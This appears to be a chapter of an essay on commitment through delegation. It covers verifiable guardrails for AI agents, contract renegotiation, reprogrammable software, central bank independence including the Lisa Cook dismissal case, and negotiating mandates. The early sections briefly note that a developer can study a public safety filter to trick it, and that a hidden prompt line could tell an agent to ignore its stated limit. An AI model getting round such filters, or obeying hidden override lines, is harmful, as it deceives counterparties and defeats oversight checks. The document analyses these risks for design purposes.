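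In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this method to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a public safety filter, while keeping the agent itself, including its system prompt, private. In their tests, the check caught every attempt to alter the filter's code, the signed statement or the reply. Running the system in the protected environment slowed it by 25% to 38%. Producing a proof added a tenth of a second, and checking one took about five milliseconds. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary one.

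The same design could work for Schelling's house buyer, who values the house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. A public program could block any offer above $16,000, while the private agent inside it knew the buyer's valuation. The seller wouldn't have to see the prompt, because no prompt could get a higher offer past the program. A numerical limit is also easier to enforce than a ban on unsafe material. The content filter that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of such material, and they warn that a developer can study a public filter to trick it. But even a simple limit fails if the private agent can exploit a flaw in the program around it.

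Many agents send their requests to a model on another company's servers, where the agent's owner can't install special hardware. For such agents, Grigor and colleagues propose a document that lists each part of the agent along with a way to verify it. They favour "web proofs", in which a third party helps run the encrypted connection to the model provider and signs a record of the exchange without being able to read it. Requests typically took less than three times as long with this method. Mathematical proofs of the model's whole computation would require less trust, but they estimated the overhead at 100 to 10,000 times.

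Web proofs let the owner reveal some of the exchange and hide the rest, which helps protect passwords but is risky when the proof is evidence of a commitment. A buyer could reveal the line "never offer more than $16,000" and hide a later line telling the agent to ignore that limit if the seller refuses. To rule this out, the seller would need to see the whole prompt, which might also reveal that the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Both sides could instead agree on a program that reads the prompt, reports only whether the limit is binding, and provably erases the rest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions that an AI system could usefully commit to erasing private information.

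Other designs check the prompt or policy too. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes signed reports that cover an agent's code, models, policy and inputs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares a hash of the system prompt with the hash of an approved version before the agent runs. A match shows only that the prompt is the approved one, which is of little use to a rival who hasn't read it and doesn't trust whoever approved it. ATI is also a simulation whose checks run inside the same process as the system and produce no signed report for an outsider. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) suggests rerunning the declared model on recorded inputs when trusted hardware isn't available, as is usual for models in the cloud. To do this, a rival would need the inputs, which normally include the private prompt.

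Even a perfect proof covers only the messages it is attached to. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that whoever hosts the agent can still delay or suppress its messages. In the house sale, the seller could verify that an offer of $16,000 came from a program that cannot go higher, but could not rule out a second agent with a higher limit. Schelling's buyer was bound because the board could not meet for months. The owner of an AI agent can email a better offer the same afternoon, and a seller who knows this has good reason to wait.

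## Changing the instructions after the rival has reacted

In the quantity game, suppose the owner of firm 1 has openly hired a manager who ignores costs. The rival expects firm 1 to produce 40 units and has cut its own output to 20, so firm 1 would earn 800. If the owner now secretly orders 30 units instead, the price rises from 40 to 50 and firm 1 earns 900.

The manager would have to agree to this, because 30 units bring in revenue of 1,500 instead of 1,600. But a manager paid 1% of revenue loses only 1, and the owner can cover that from the extra 100.

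The rival can work this out before choosing its output. If it expects the owner to make 30 units, it should make 25. The owner's best answer to 25 is 27.5, the rival's best answer to 27.5 is 26.25, and so on until both firms make about 26.7 units and earn 711 each, as they would without delegation. A public contract that the owner can secretly replace therefore creates no more commitment than a secret contract, and Katz found that secret contracts commit nobody under ideal conditions.

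*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) notes that a contract is easier to undo than a capital investment such as a factory, because a firm can cancel the contract as soon as both parties would gain from doing so. Most early models of strategic delegation, including those of Fershtman and Judd and of Sklivas, left out this possibility.

Promising never to renegotiate doesn't help much. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, note that courts don't usually stop two parties from replacing a contract they both want to replace. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, write that courts also generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid changes. They cite a 1919 New York case in which Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote "Those who make a contract, may unmake it" when he rejected such a clause.

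### How private information can keep a contract in place

A contract that deters a rival usually contains a threat that the principal would rather not carry out. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the principal and the other party to the contract can drop the threat and share the gain. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, conclude that contracts have no strategic effect if nothing hinders renegotiation. Economists have mostly studied renegotiation that is hindered because one party knows something the other doesn't.

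Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, modelled an incumbent firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out. The competitor sees the contract and decides whether to enter, after which the firm and the workers can change the terms. If they both know the relevant facts, they will agree to cut output once the competitor has entered, so the contract doesn't deter entry. If one side has private information, output can stay higher than is best for the firm, because the other side can't trust the reasons given for a cut.

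An entry game in Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* shows how this works. The entrant loses 1 if the incumbent fights and gains 2 if the incumbent accommodates. The incumbent's costs are either low or high, and only the incumbent learns which. Suppose accommodating earns the incumbent 1 more than fighting if its costs are low, and 6 more if they are high. Before the entrant decides whether to enter, the incumbent signs a contract to pay its union a penalty if it accommodates. After entry, the incumbent can offer the union new terms.

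A penalty of 7 would make the incumbent fight regardless of its costs. The union would then collect nothing, so it would accept 0.5 to cancel the penalty. The incumbent gains from that deal even if its costs are low. The entrant expects this, so it enters.

A penalty of 5 works better. A high-cost incumbent accommodates and pays it, while a low-cost incumbent fights. The low-cost incumbent would still like to buy its way out, but accommodating is worth only 1 more to it than fighting, so it will offer less than 1. A high-cost incumbent would make the same offer to avoid paying 5, and the union can't tell the two apart. If there is a one-in-four chance that costs are high, the old contract is worth 1.25 to the union on average, so the union refuses. The entrant now has a three-in-four chance of losing 1 and a one-in-four chance of gaining 2, so it stays out. It would stay out whenever the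 chance of low costs is above 2/3.

If the penalty is smaller or high costs are rarer, the union may refuse only if it takes the request as a sign of high costs. Gerratana and Koçkesen's definition of a renegotiation-proof contract allows the union to make this inference, so some contracts that meet the definition would not be renegotiation-proof if the union were more trusting.

The threat survives because it doesn't apply in the case where carrying it out would hurt the incumbent most. The stubborn program on the bridge has no such exception, and in this model the parties always renegotiate unconditional threats.

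The missing information can also be about what the rival has done. In Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game, a low offer leaves the responder $1 and a high offer leaves $5. For a small fee, a backer agrees to pay the responder $2 for rejecting an offer, so the responder will reject the low offer and accept the high one. After a low offer, the backer and responder would both gain from changing the contract, for example by having the backer pay $1.50 for an acceptance instead. But in Gerratana and Koçkesen's 2009 model, the backer can't see the offer, and a responder with the high offer would ask for the same $1.50. The backer expects proposers to make the high offer, so it refuses to change the contract, and the responder would still reject a low offer.

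The commitment also requires that no one can prove afterwards what the offer was. Otherwise the responder could propose new terms that apply only if the offer was low. An AI agent that keeps a verifiable log of its negotiations would make the offer provable and so undo the commitment.

Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, study agents who act at the same time, as in the quantity and price games. The principals announce their contracts publicly but can secretly renegotiate them, both before and after each agent learns private information about itself. The announcement still matters because an agent can turn down the new terms and keep the announced ones, which limits what the principal can replace them with. Whether the announcement commits a firm depends on whether the agents' choices are strategic substitutes or complements, and on whether the rival's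 action directly helps or hurts the principal.

Even a contract that survives renegotiation works less reliably if the rival can't see it. In the entry game, a visible contract with the right penalty keeps the entrant out for certain when low costs are likely enough. If the contract is hidden, there is also an equilibrium in which the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates it. Semenov and Wright (2011), in *Entry deterrence via renegotiation-proof non-exclusive contracts*, show that contracts between firms at different stages of a supply chain can survive renegotiation and deter entry even without private information.

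### Software has no right to refuse

In all these models, someone other than the principal has to agree to the change. Attar and colleagues found a way to make this right to refuse more useful. In their model, an employer ties a worker's pay to results so that the worker will make an effort. Afterward, both would like to swap the risky pay for a fixed sum, but a worker who expects the swap has no reason to make an effort.

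Attar and colleagues' solution is a contract that lets the worker secretly report any offer to renegotiate. The contract then flips a coin that only the worker sees, and either improves or worsens the worker's original terms. The worker accepts the employer's new offer if the original terms got worse and rejects it if they improved, in which case the employer has to pay the improved terms. On average this costs the employer more than leaving the contract alone, so the employer never makes an offer. Attar and colleagues wrote a trial version as a smart contract. Their model has no rival, and it relies on the old terms staying in force until both parties agree to new ones. They point out that the method doesn't generally carry over to settings where one party can withdraw the contract alone.

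The owner of a program can usually change its instructions without anyone's consent. Firm 1's owner has to compensate a manager for the bonus lost in changing from 40 units to 30, but can make the same change to a program by editing one number. With a program, there is also no union or backer whose suspicions could block the change. A human delegate isn't always a better commitment than software, since the manager's consent cost the owner only 1. But a human delegate can veto the change, and private information can make that veto a real obstacle.

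Something outside the software must make it hard to rewrite, but rewriting need not be impossible. In the quantity game, a program that makes 40 units is credible if rewriting it would cost firm 1 more than 100. If rewriting costs 25, firm 1 can still commit to 33.3 units, because once the rival has responded by making 23.3, cutting back would add only 25 to firm 1's profit. Firm 1 then earns 778, which gives it three quarters of the gain from full commitment with a quarter of the rewriting cost.

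The owner gains from the change to 30 units only if the rival learns of it too late to respond. If the rival could see the change and raise its own output to 25, firm 1 would earn 750, less than the 800 it gets by leaving the program alone. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes an identity scheme for AI agents in which any change to an agent's code makes its proofs of identity fail. The scheme would expose the rewrite but not prevent it, so it would not help a rival that has already made its 20 units.

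### What makes rewriting slow or costly

A slow update cycle can create the necessary delay. If the owner can change the program only on the first of the month, and both firms make and sell their output within the month, the rival can count on the 40 units. Gaps between updates to pricing software could work the same way. But something has to enforce the schedule. In the experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), the experimenters don't let participants adjust a pricing algorithm after submitting it for a round. A company that updates its software monthly out of habit can usually update it sooner if it wants to.

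An outside operator can enforce the commitment. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which the parties write their agreement in a formal language and run the agent inside a program called the Airlock, which a third party can host. For each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the agreement. If the proof fails, the Airlock blocks the action. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent has 30 days to arrange a family's trip for at most €2,000, using only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent has an incentive to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the hotel's rating is 5, so the agent cannot produce a valid proof for that booking.

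Schelling's house buyer could use this system to keep a $16,000 limit in place for a month, but could still pay more from a bank account that the Airlock doesn't control.

The owner could instead sign a contract to pay an outsider a penalty for changing the program. This again involves a second party who can refuse to release the owner, but the outsider, like the third party in Schelling's bet, may waive the penalty for a modest sum. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that legal contracts leave gaps and are expensive to enforce.

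Blockchains make instructions harder to change. Once a smart contract is on Ethereum, a public blockchain, nobody can change its code. Developers get round this with a proxy, a contract at a fixed address that forwards each request to a second contract containing the rules. To change the rules, the owner points the proxy to a new second contract. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) examined more than 44 million Ethereum contracts and found that about 3% were upgradeable, and that developers had upgraded only 0.34% of those.

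These figures are weak evidence that developers resist temptation, because about 90% of the contracts had only one recorded transaction, usually the one that created them. The study also left out cruder methods, such as moving the data to a new contract and sending users there.

A rival who inspects a program therefore has to check both what it does now and whether the owner can change it. If the code is private, an auditor could check instead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a way to tie an audit to the hash of the inspected code, so that outsiders can confirm that the audited program is the one running. Even then, a smart contract can hold a deposit but can't stop a factory from making 30 units, because, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, it binds only what happens on the blockchain.

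The startup Taalas builds the weights of a finished AI model into the transistors of a chip, as The Next Platform (2026) reported. The company does this for speed and simplicity, but it also prevents the owner from editing the model. The owner can still change the prompt, or unplug the chip and hand the decision to another machine.

Owners also have honest reasons to avoid making their instructions too hard to change. Qasse and colleagues explain that developers wanted upgradeable contracts partly to fix security flaws discovered after launch, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments by AI systems can rule out recourse when the stakes are high. A rival who finds an update mechanism can't tell whether the owner wants it to fix flaws or to back out of the commitment.

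Automation alone therefore doesn't commit anyone, and an owner who assumes it does can earn less as a result. Suppose firm 1 installs a program that sets its output at 40 units, and the owner intends to leave it alone but could rewrite it at any time. A rival who expects a rewrite makes 26.7 units. If the owner then leaves the program alone, the price falls to 33.3 and firm 1 earns 533, compared with 711 if the owner had never installed it.

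## Central banks, rules versus discretion, and the cost of overruling a delegate

A government that promises low inflation is much like an owner who could rewrite the program at any time. People agree on wages and prices based on the inflation they expect, and the government may then prefer higher inflation. Many countries have responded by handing control of interest rates to a central bank whose officials the government can't easily dismiss. This is probably the largest real case of delegation as commitment, and economists have argued about it for half a century.

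### Why people don't believe a promise of low inflation

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) described a general problem now called time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if the policymaker who chose it would later want to abandon it, even if nothing unexpected happens. In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But people know that the government will want to protect them if they build anyway, so they build.

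A government doesn't have to be greedy or foolish to face this problem. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it can arise even in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

Barro and Gordon applied the idea to inflation in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983). In a simple version, the government tries to minimise

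loss = π² + λ(output gap − k)².

Here π is inflation and the output gap is how far output is above its normal level, both in per cent. The government wants output to be k per cent above normal, perhaps because taxes hold normal output too low, and λ is the weight it gives to output. Inflation raises output only when it is higher than people expected, so the output gap equals b × (π − expected π).

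Suppose λ and b are both 1 and k is 2. If everyone believes a promise of zero inflation and the government keeps it, output is normal and the loss is 4. If the government instead creates inflation of 1, output rises by 1 and the loss falls to 2. People can see this temptation, so instead of zero they will expect the rate at which the government no longer gains by going higher, which is λbk, or 2 in this example. Inflation is then 2, and because nobody is surprised, output is no higher than with zero inflation and the loss is 8.

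A government that could bind itself would have a loss of 4 instead of 8. Reputation might bind it without any delegate, as Barro and Gordon showed in a second paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). Suppose that after a broken promise everyone expects inflation of 2 for a year. Breaking the promise then lowers the government's loss by 2 this year and raises it by 4 next year, so the government will keep its promise if it gives next year more than half the weight of this year. A government facing an election in the spring may give next year less weight than that and break its promise.

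### A banker who cares more about inflation

The government could pass a law requiring zero inflation at all times. But shocks that nobody foresaw when agreeing wages, such as a jump in the price of oil, also move output. Suppose these shocks raise or lower output by 2, with equal probability. A government free to react will use inflation to offset part of each shock, but a strict rule forbids this.

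Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who gives inflation more weight than society does. In the example, this banker has a λ below 1. When b is 1, average inflation is 2λ, and the banker leaves a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of each shock uncorrected. Cutting λ from 1 to 0.25 lowers average inflation from 2 to 0.5 but raises the uncorrected share of each shock from 50% to 80%.

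The last column of the table measures the result by society's own preferences, with λ = 1.

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Share of shock left uncorrected | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, λ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 10 |
| Conservative banker, λ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 80% | 6.97 |
| Strict rule of zero inflation | 0 | 100% | 8 |
| Banker with λ = 1 and a penalty for inflation | 0 | 50% | 6 |

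Rogoff found that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. The best λ in this example is about 0.31. It is always below society's because a small distortion does less harm than the other side's response does good, as with firm 1's manager. If the shocks were of size 5 instead of 2, a banker with λ = 0.25 would do worse than a government that kept the decision for itself.

The bottom row comes from Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995). The banker has the same preferences as society but also faces a penalty, such as a cut in salary, for each percentage point of inflation. In the example, a penalty of 4 per point exactly cancels the temptation to surprise people. Because the penalty is the same for every point, the banker still offsets half of every shock.

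Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a government could get the same result without changing anyone's pay. It would give the bank an inflation target equal to the rate society wants minus the expected bias. If society wanted 2% and the bias was 2 points, the target would be zero. Inflation would then average 2%, and the government might find it hard to explain why it had planned for the bank to overshoot its target.

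### Overruling the bank at a price

Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) keeps Rogoff's conservative central banker but lets the government overrule the banker at a fixed cost. That cost might be a fight in the legislature or a scare in the bond market.

Suppose the banker's λ is 0.25, the public expects inflation of 0.5, and overruling the bank adds 4.5 to the government's loss. (This ignores how the possibility of overruling affects expectations.) If a shock lowers output by 2, the bank sets inflation at 0.9. The government would prefer 2.25, but moving inflation to that level would reduce its loss by only about 3.6, so it does not overrule the bank.

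If the shock is 4, the bank would like to set inflation at 1.3, but the government would then gain 7.6 by overruling it. The bank anticipates this and raises inflation to 1.75, just enough to make overruling not worth the cost. In Lohmann's model, the bank therefore makes its own decisions in ordinary times and gives way in large shocks, and the government doesn't have to use its power.

With these numbers, the bank starts to give in to the government when a shock lowers output by more than 2.5. In a boom, it gives in only when the shock raises output by more than 7.5, because the government wants more inflation than the bank does even without a shock.

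A commitment can therefore survive the possibility of an override, as long as the cost of overriding exceeds what the government would gain from it in an ordinary year. In this example, the government would gain about 1.1 by overruling the bank in a year with no shock, so a cost below that would make the bank's independence worthless. An infinite cost would bring back Rogoff's problem of a banker who does too little in a slump.

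### McCallum's objection

Lohmann's model takes the cost of overruling as given, but the economist Bennett McCallum doubted that governments could count on such a cost. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, he argued that if the inability to commit is a problem at all, it is a problem for the government and the central bank together. The legislature that made the bank independent can change the law. A government that promised to penalise the banker for inflation won't want to collect the penalty once people have agreed their wages, because by then it wants the inflation too. In *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum concluded that contracts between governments and central banks move the temptation to whoever enforces the contract rather than removing it, much as an incumbent and its union are tempted to drop their threat once a competitor has entered.

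This is a strong objection to Walsh's contract, which needs the government to punish the banker for doing what the government now wants. The objection is weaker if the arrangement is costly to change. In the version without shocks, suppose the government must bear some cost to dismiss the banker and set inflation itself. If the cost is zero, the banker can't hold inflation below 2. If it is 0.5, the banker can hold inflation at 1, and society's loss is 5, compared with 8 under discretion and 4 under full commitment. Holding inflation at zero takes a cost of 2. A quarter of that cost therefore gives three quarters of the reduction in loss, the same proportion as when firm 1 faced a cost of rewriting its program.

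McCallum also objected that economists shouldn't assume central banks will give in to the temptation. A bank can respond to every shock and still keep average inflation low, because one doesn't necessarily affect the other. In the example, a banker who understands that chasing extra output achieves nothing can stop chasing it, which amounts to setting k to zero. If most central bankers are like this, nobody needs to look for one with unusual preferences. Independence would then serve the more modest purpose of protecting sensible officials from politicians whose k is still 2.

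### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

Alesina and Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, but their growth was not slower or more variable, and their unemployment was not higher. The finding on variability is somewhat at odds with Rogoff's model, in which a conservative central banker lowers inflation but makes output more variable.

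A larger comparison, covering 72 countries, is more helpful on McCallum's objection. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors lost their jobs more often. Legal independence seems to have done little if governments could remove the governor anyway. Binder (2018) found that about a tenth of central banks face political pressure on average, and that this pressure goes with higher and more persistent inflation.

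None of this proves that independence causes low inflation. Posen's *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) argued that countries with a financial sector strongly opposed to inflation tend to get both low inflation and an independent central bank, so independence itself may do little to lower inflation. Comparing countries before and after they changed their laws is also difficult, because many changed them while inflation was falling in much of the world. Forder's *The fallacies of central bank independence* (2022) describes the spread of independence up to 1998 as an extraordinarily rapid global revolution. Inflation also fell during those years in countries that did not change their laws.

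Other critics object to the aim as well as the evidence. The usual case for independence is that governments are prone to inflation and that independence is the cure. Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, rejects both claims and argues that the arrangement entrenches particular economic interests. Even if Palley is only partly right, a conservative banker can hurt some people more than others. When the banker leaves 80% of a slump uncorrected, the people who lose their jobs suffer much of the harm.

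The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation in rich countries looks real, but the size of the causal effect is uncertain. The evidence on dismissals fits the theory best, since under the theory independence matters only when a government would find it hard to take back.

### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

The United States has been testing that condition since August 2025. President Donald Trump, who has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed). Trump accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Cook denies it, and prosecutors have not charged her. No president had fired a Fed governor before (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). The Justice Department also tried to investigate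 Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, but a judge threw out its subpoenas and the department later dropped the case.

Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, and the law lets a president remove one only "for cause". In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this protection is constitutional and that a governor must get notice and a hearing before removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Governor Cook kept her job while the litigation continued.

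On the same day, the Court let presidents fire the heads of most other independent agencies at will. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, reported that this overturned a 91-year-old precedent. The ruling also weakens the American version of Majone's argument that politicians make promises credible by handing power to independent regulators, because five judges could remove the protection from dismissal that an investor might have relied on.

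The Fed's own protection is incomplete. The ruling's majority said in a footnote that Trump could try again to fire Cook if he gave proper notice, and it didn't decide whether the allegations against her amount to cause. According to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026), the decision is narrow enough that presidents could still fire governors if they establish cause more carefully. In October, Trump set up a three-member committee to advise on whether there is cause. One member, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, had already said there was.

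Cook refused in November to appear before the committee, and her lawyer called the hearing a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). Officials have threatened to go ahead without her. The new date is 14 December (EconoTimes, *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms*, 2026).

Trump has not got lower rates. Kevin Warsh became Fed chair in May, and in July Trump still wanted a cut but promised to defer to Warsh (Halaschak, 2026, *Trump says he will defer to Warsh on rate hike*). In September the Fed instead raised rates for the first time in more than three years (CBS News, 2026, *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*). In October it left them unchanged, with Cook dissenting, and officials signalled that they might well raise them again by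 the end of the year (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*).

McCallum was right that a principal who disagrees with the delegate may try to take the decision back. But whether the president can do so turned out to depend partly on judges, whom he can't instruct. This makes overruling the delegate harder. After more than a year of litigation, the president has not managed to replace one person on a committee with twelve votes. Overruling could quickly become easier, though, because the result would have been reversed if a single judge had changed their mind.

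A president can also wait for terms to end and appoint more agreeable people, which is slower but legal. Warsh's appointment shows that this doesn't always work, at least not immediately. The September rise is only weak evidence of independence, because inflation was above the Fed's 2% target and even a compliant board might have felt it had to act. A better test would be whether people expected higher inflation when Cook's dismissal looked likely, because the purpose of the delegation is to change those expectations.

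### How far the precedent extends

Central banks show that delegation can make a promise believable, but the promise is to the public, which isn't a rival. A worker negotiating next year's wages wants to predict inflation, not defeat the central bank. The government and the public can both gain when expected inflation falls. In Chicken, A's program benefits A at B's expense, and B can install one too. The success of central banks is therefore poor evidence that a threat against another firm or state would work, or that the other side wouldn't respond with its own commitment.

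A central bank is also a very different delegate from a program with one instruction. The Fed's governors study the economy, vote and publish their reasons. They can dissent, as Cook did, and change course at the next meeting if they were wrong. Members of Congress question the chair. At one hearing after Warsh's appointment, they pressed him on inflation and the Fed's independence, the website Legis1 reported. Congress also sets the Fed's goals, so officials have discretion over how to pursue low inflation and high employment, but not over whether to pursue them.

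The strict zero-inflation rule in the table is closer to a simple program. It removes the temptation completely, yet it does worse than the conservative banker because it ignores the shocks. A better program, which offset half of every shock and kept average inflation at zero, would match the loss of 6 under Walsh's contract. But somebody would have to specify in advance how to recognise and measure a shock, and economists often disagree about that for months afterwards.

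Lohmann's costly override also depends on time. Interest rates take months to affect prices, so a legislature or a court can argue about a decision before most of the damage is done. An automated system that retaliates within minutes would need some other way to penalize overruling without preventing it.

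## Bargaining through an agent with a limited mandate

People who send a delegate to negotiate often give it less freedom than a central bank has. They give the delegate a mandate, which is a range of outcomes it may accept.

Suppose A and B have to agree on how to divide 100, and both get nothing if they can't. If they bargain in person and are equally patient, they will probably take 50 each. Now A sends a delegate who may not accept less than 60, and B knows this. B can have 40 or nothing, so B takes 40.

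The delegate doesn't have to be good at arguing. Schelling thought intelligence and debating skill could even be handicaps in this kind of bargaining, since a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to look as obstinate as someone who really is obstinate.

A delegate with something of its own at stake can get more than the minimum its mandate allows. Economists often predict the result of bargaining with a formula John Nash proposed in 1950, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing. If A only forbids the delegate to accept less than 60, the formula maximises x(100 − x), where x is A's share and must be at least 60, so A gets 60. But if A pays the delegate a commission only on what exceeds 60, the delegate gains nothing from a deal at 60. The formula then maximises (x − 60)(100 − x), which gives A 80 before paying the commission.

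The limit may be too high for the other side to accept. If B could get 45 elsewhere, B would refuse 40 and A would get nothing. A would have got 27.5 under Nash's formula by bargaining in person. A may not know B's alternatives, so A has to weigh a better deal against a greater chance of no deal.

One of Schelling's examples is a union that wants $2 an hour and expects the company to offer $1.60. Before the talks, union officials persuade the members that the company can afford $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less. The officials can then truthfully tell the company that they might lose their positions if they settled for $1.60. They have narrowed their own mandate, and the company faces a strike that the officials can't prevent.

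A limit is easier to defend if it is a round number or follows from a principle. Schelling found it hard to imagine a firm commitment to $2.07½, because the other side could ask why not $2.02¼. A principle, such as tying wages to the cost of living, could justify $2.07½ if it happened to produce that figure. A program can hold to $2.07½ as firmly as to $2, but the other side might still expect its owner to abandon the figure because it is arbitrary.

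### Delegates with different tastes

A principal can also change the result without setting a limit, by choosing a delegate whose preferences differ from their own. Under Nash's formula, a side that is more afraid of losing the deal gets a smaller share. Suppose A is risk-averse and values a sum of money at its square root, while B values money in proportion to the amount. The formula gives A 33.3 out of 100 and B 66.7. If A sends a delegate who values money as B does, the two sides split the money evenly.

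According to Segendorff's *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (1998), Crawford and Varian studied this incentive in 1979 and found that under Nash's formula each side should claim not to be risk-averse at all, whatever the other side claims. This does no harm if the only issue is dividing a sum of money, because both sides then get half.

Delegation can do harm when people are trading different goods. The delegates make the deal that suits their own tastes, so the goods can end up with the wrong people. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, modelled two parties who choose their negotiators at the same time. In the main case, each party sends a negotiator whose tastes differ from its own, unless the two parties have identical tastes. One party may gain while the other loses, but often both lose.

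In Segendorff's model, the damage depends on how much power the delegates have. Two countries each divide their resources between health care, which helps only their own citizens, and cutting emissions, which helps both countries. Each country has a reason to send a delegate who cares more about health care than it does, because the other side has to offer such a delegate more. The table shows the results for two identical countries.

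| | Share of resources spent on cutting emissions | Payoff to each country |
|---|---|---|
| The principals negotiate in person | 90% | 1.340 |
| Delegates negotiate, but the principals decide what to do if talks fail | 86% | 1.327 |
| Nobody negotiates | 80% | 1.278 |
| Delegates negotiate and also decide what to do if talks fail | 75% | 1.223 |

A delegate who cares little about emissions and controls policy if talks break down is a threat to the other country. That threat wins concessions if only one country makes it. If both do, they agree to smaller emissions cuts than they would have made without negotiating. Segendorff also let the principals choose how much power to delegate, and they delegated all of it.

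By this logic, a firm that lets a program negotiate with a supplier takes a smaller risk than one that also lets the program cancel the contract if the talks fail. But letting the program cancel puts more pressure on the supplier.

### When both sides try to commit

If A and B both send delegates who can't accept less than 60, there is no deal. But mandates are rarely certain to hold. A principal may relent at the last minute, or the other side may discover that the limit was a bluff. In 1982, Crawford built a theory of disagreement on this kind of uncertainty.

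In a simple version, A and B are still dividing 100, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to try to commit to 60. Each attempt holds with probability q. If only one side's commitment holds, that side gets 60 and the other gets 40. If neither holds, they get 50 each, and if both hold, they get nothing.

If both sides try, they reach an impasse with probability q² and otherwise average 50 each, so each expects 50(1 − q²). If only one side tries, the flexible side gets 40 with probability q and 50 otherwise, or 50 − 10q on average. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

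| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tries to commit | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Only A tries | 51, 49 | 59, 41 |
| Both try | 49.5, 49.5 | 9.5, 9.5 |

When q is 0.1, each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. So both try, and each ends up half a point worse off than if neither had. They fail to agree one time in a hundred. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) summarises a similar result from Crawford's model, that some risk of disagreement is unavoidable if backing down is unlikely to carry a large penalty.

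When q is 0.9, each side wants to be the only one committed, as in the game of Chicken. If A can visibly commit first, B should stay flexible and accept an average of 41. If neither can go first, the symmetric solution is for each to try to commit about 22% of the time. They then reach an impasse in 4% of cases and average 48 each.

Once q exceeds 1/5, each side tries to commit with probability 1/(5q), so the chance that both commitments hold stays at 4%. More reliable commitments don't cause more impasses in this example, because each side attempts them less often.

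Greedier demands cause more impasses. If each side can try to commit to 90 instead of 60, and q is still 0.9, impasses rise from 4% to 64% and the average payoff falls from 48 to 18. A side that stays flexible when the other has committed to 90 gets only 10, so it has little reason not to try to commit too.

Two stubborn sides can still reach agreement. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models bargainers who are committed only to the extent that conceding carries a penalty. If they are familiar with each other, they agree immediately.

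### Deals that need approval at home

In international talks, a negotiator's mandate often depends on who has to approve the deal at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described such talks as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with one another and with their own legislators, voters and interest groups at the same time. Putnam called the set of deals that a leader could get approved at home the "win-set".

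Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and A's legislature will approve any deal that gives A at least 60, while B's will approve any deal that gives B at least 30. A's share then has to be between 60 and 70. A's negotiator can truthfully say that 50 would never pass, so A benefits from having the stricter legislature. But if B's legislature also insists on 60, no deal is possible, even if both leaders would accept 50. Putnam gave the example of Britain and Argentina, whose negotiators reached several tentative agreements on the Falkland Islands before the 1982 war but could not get them accepted at home.

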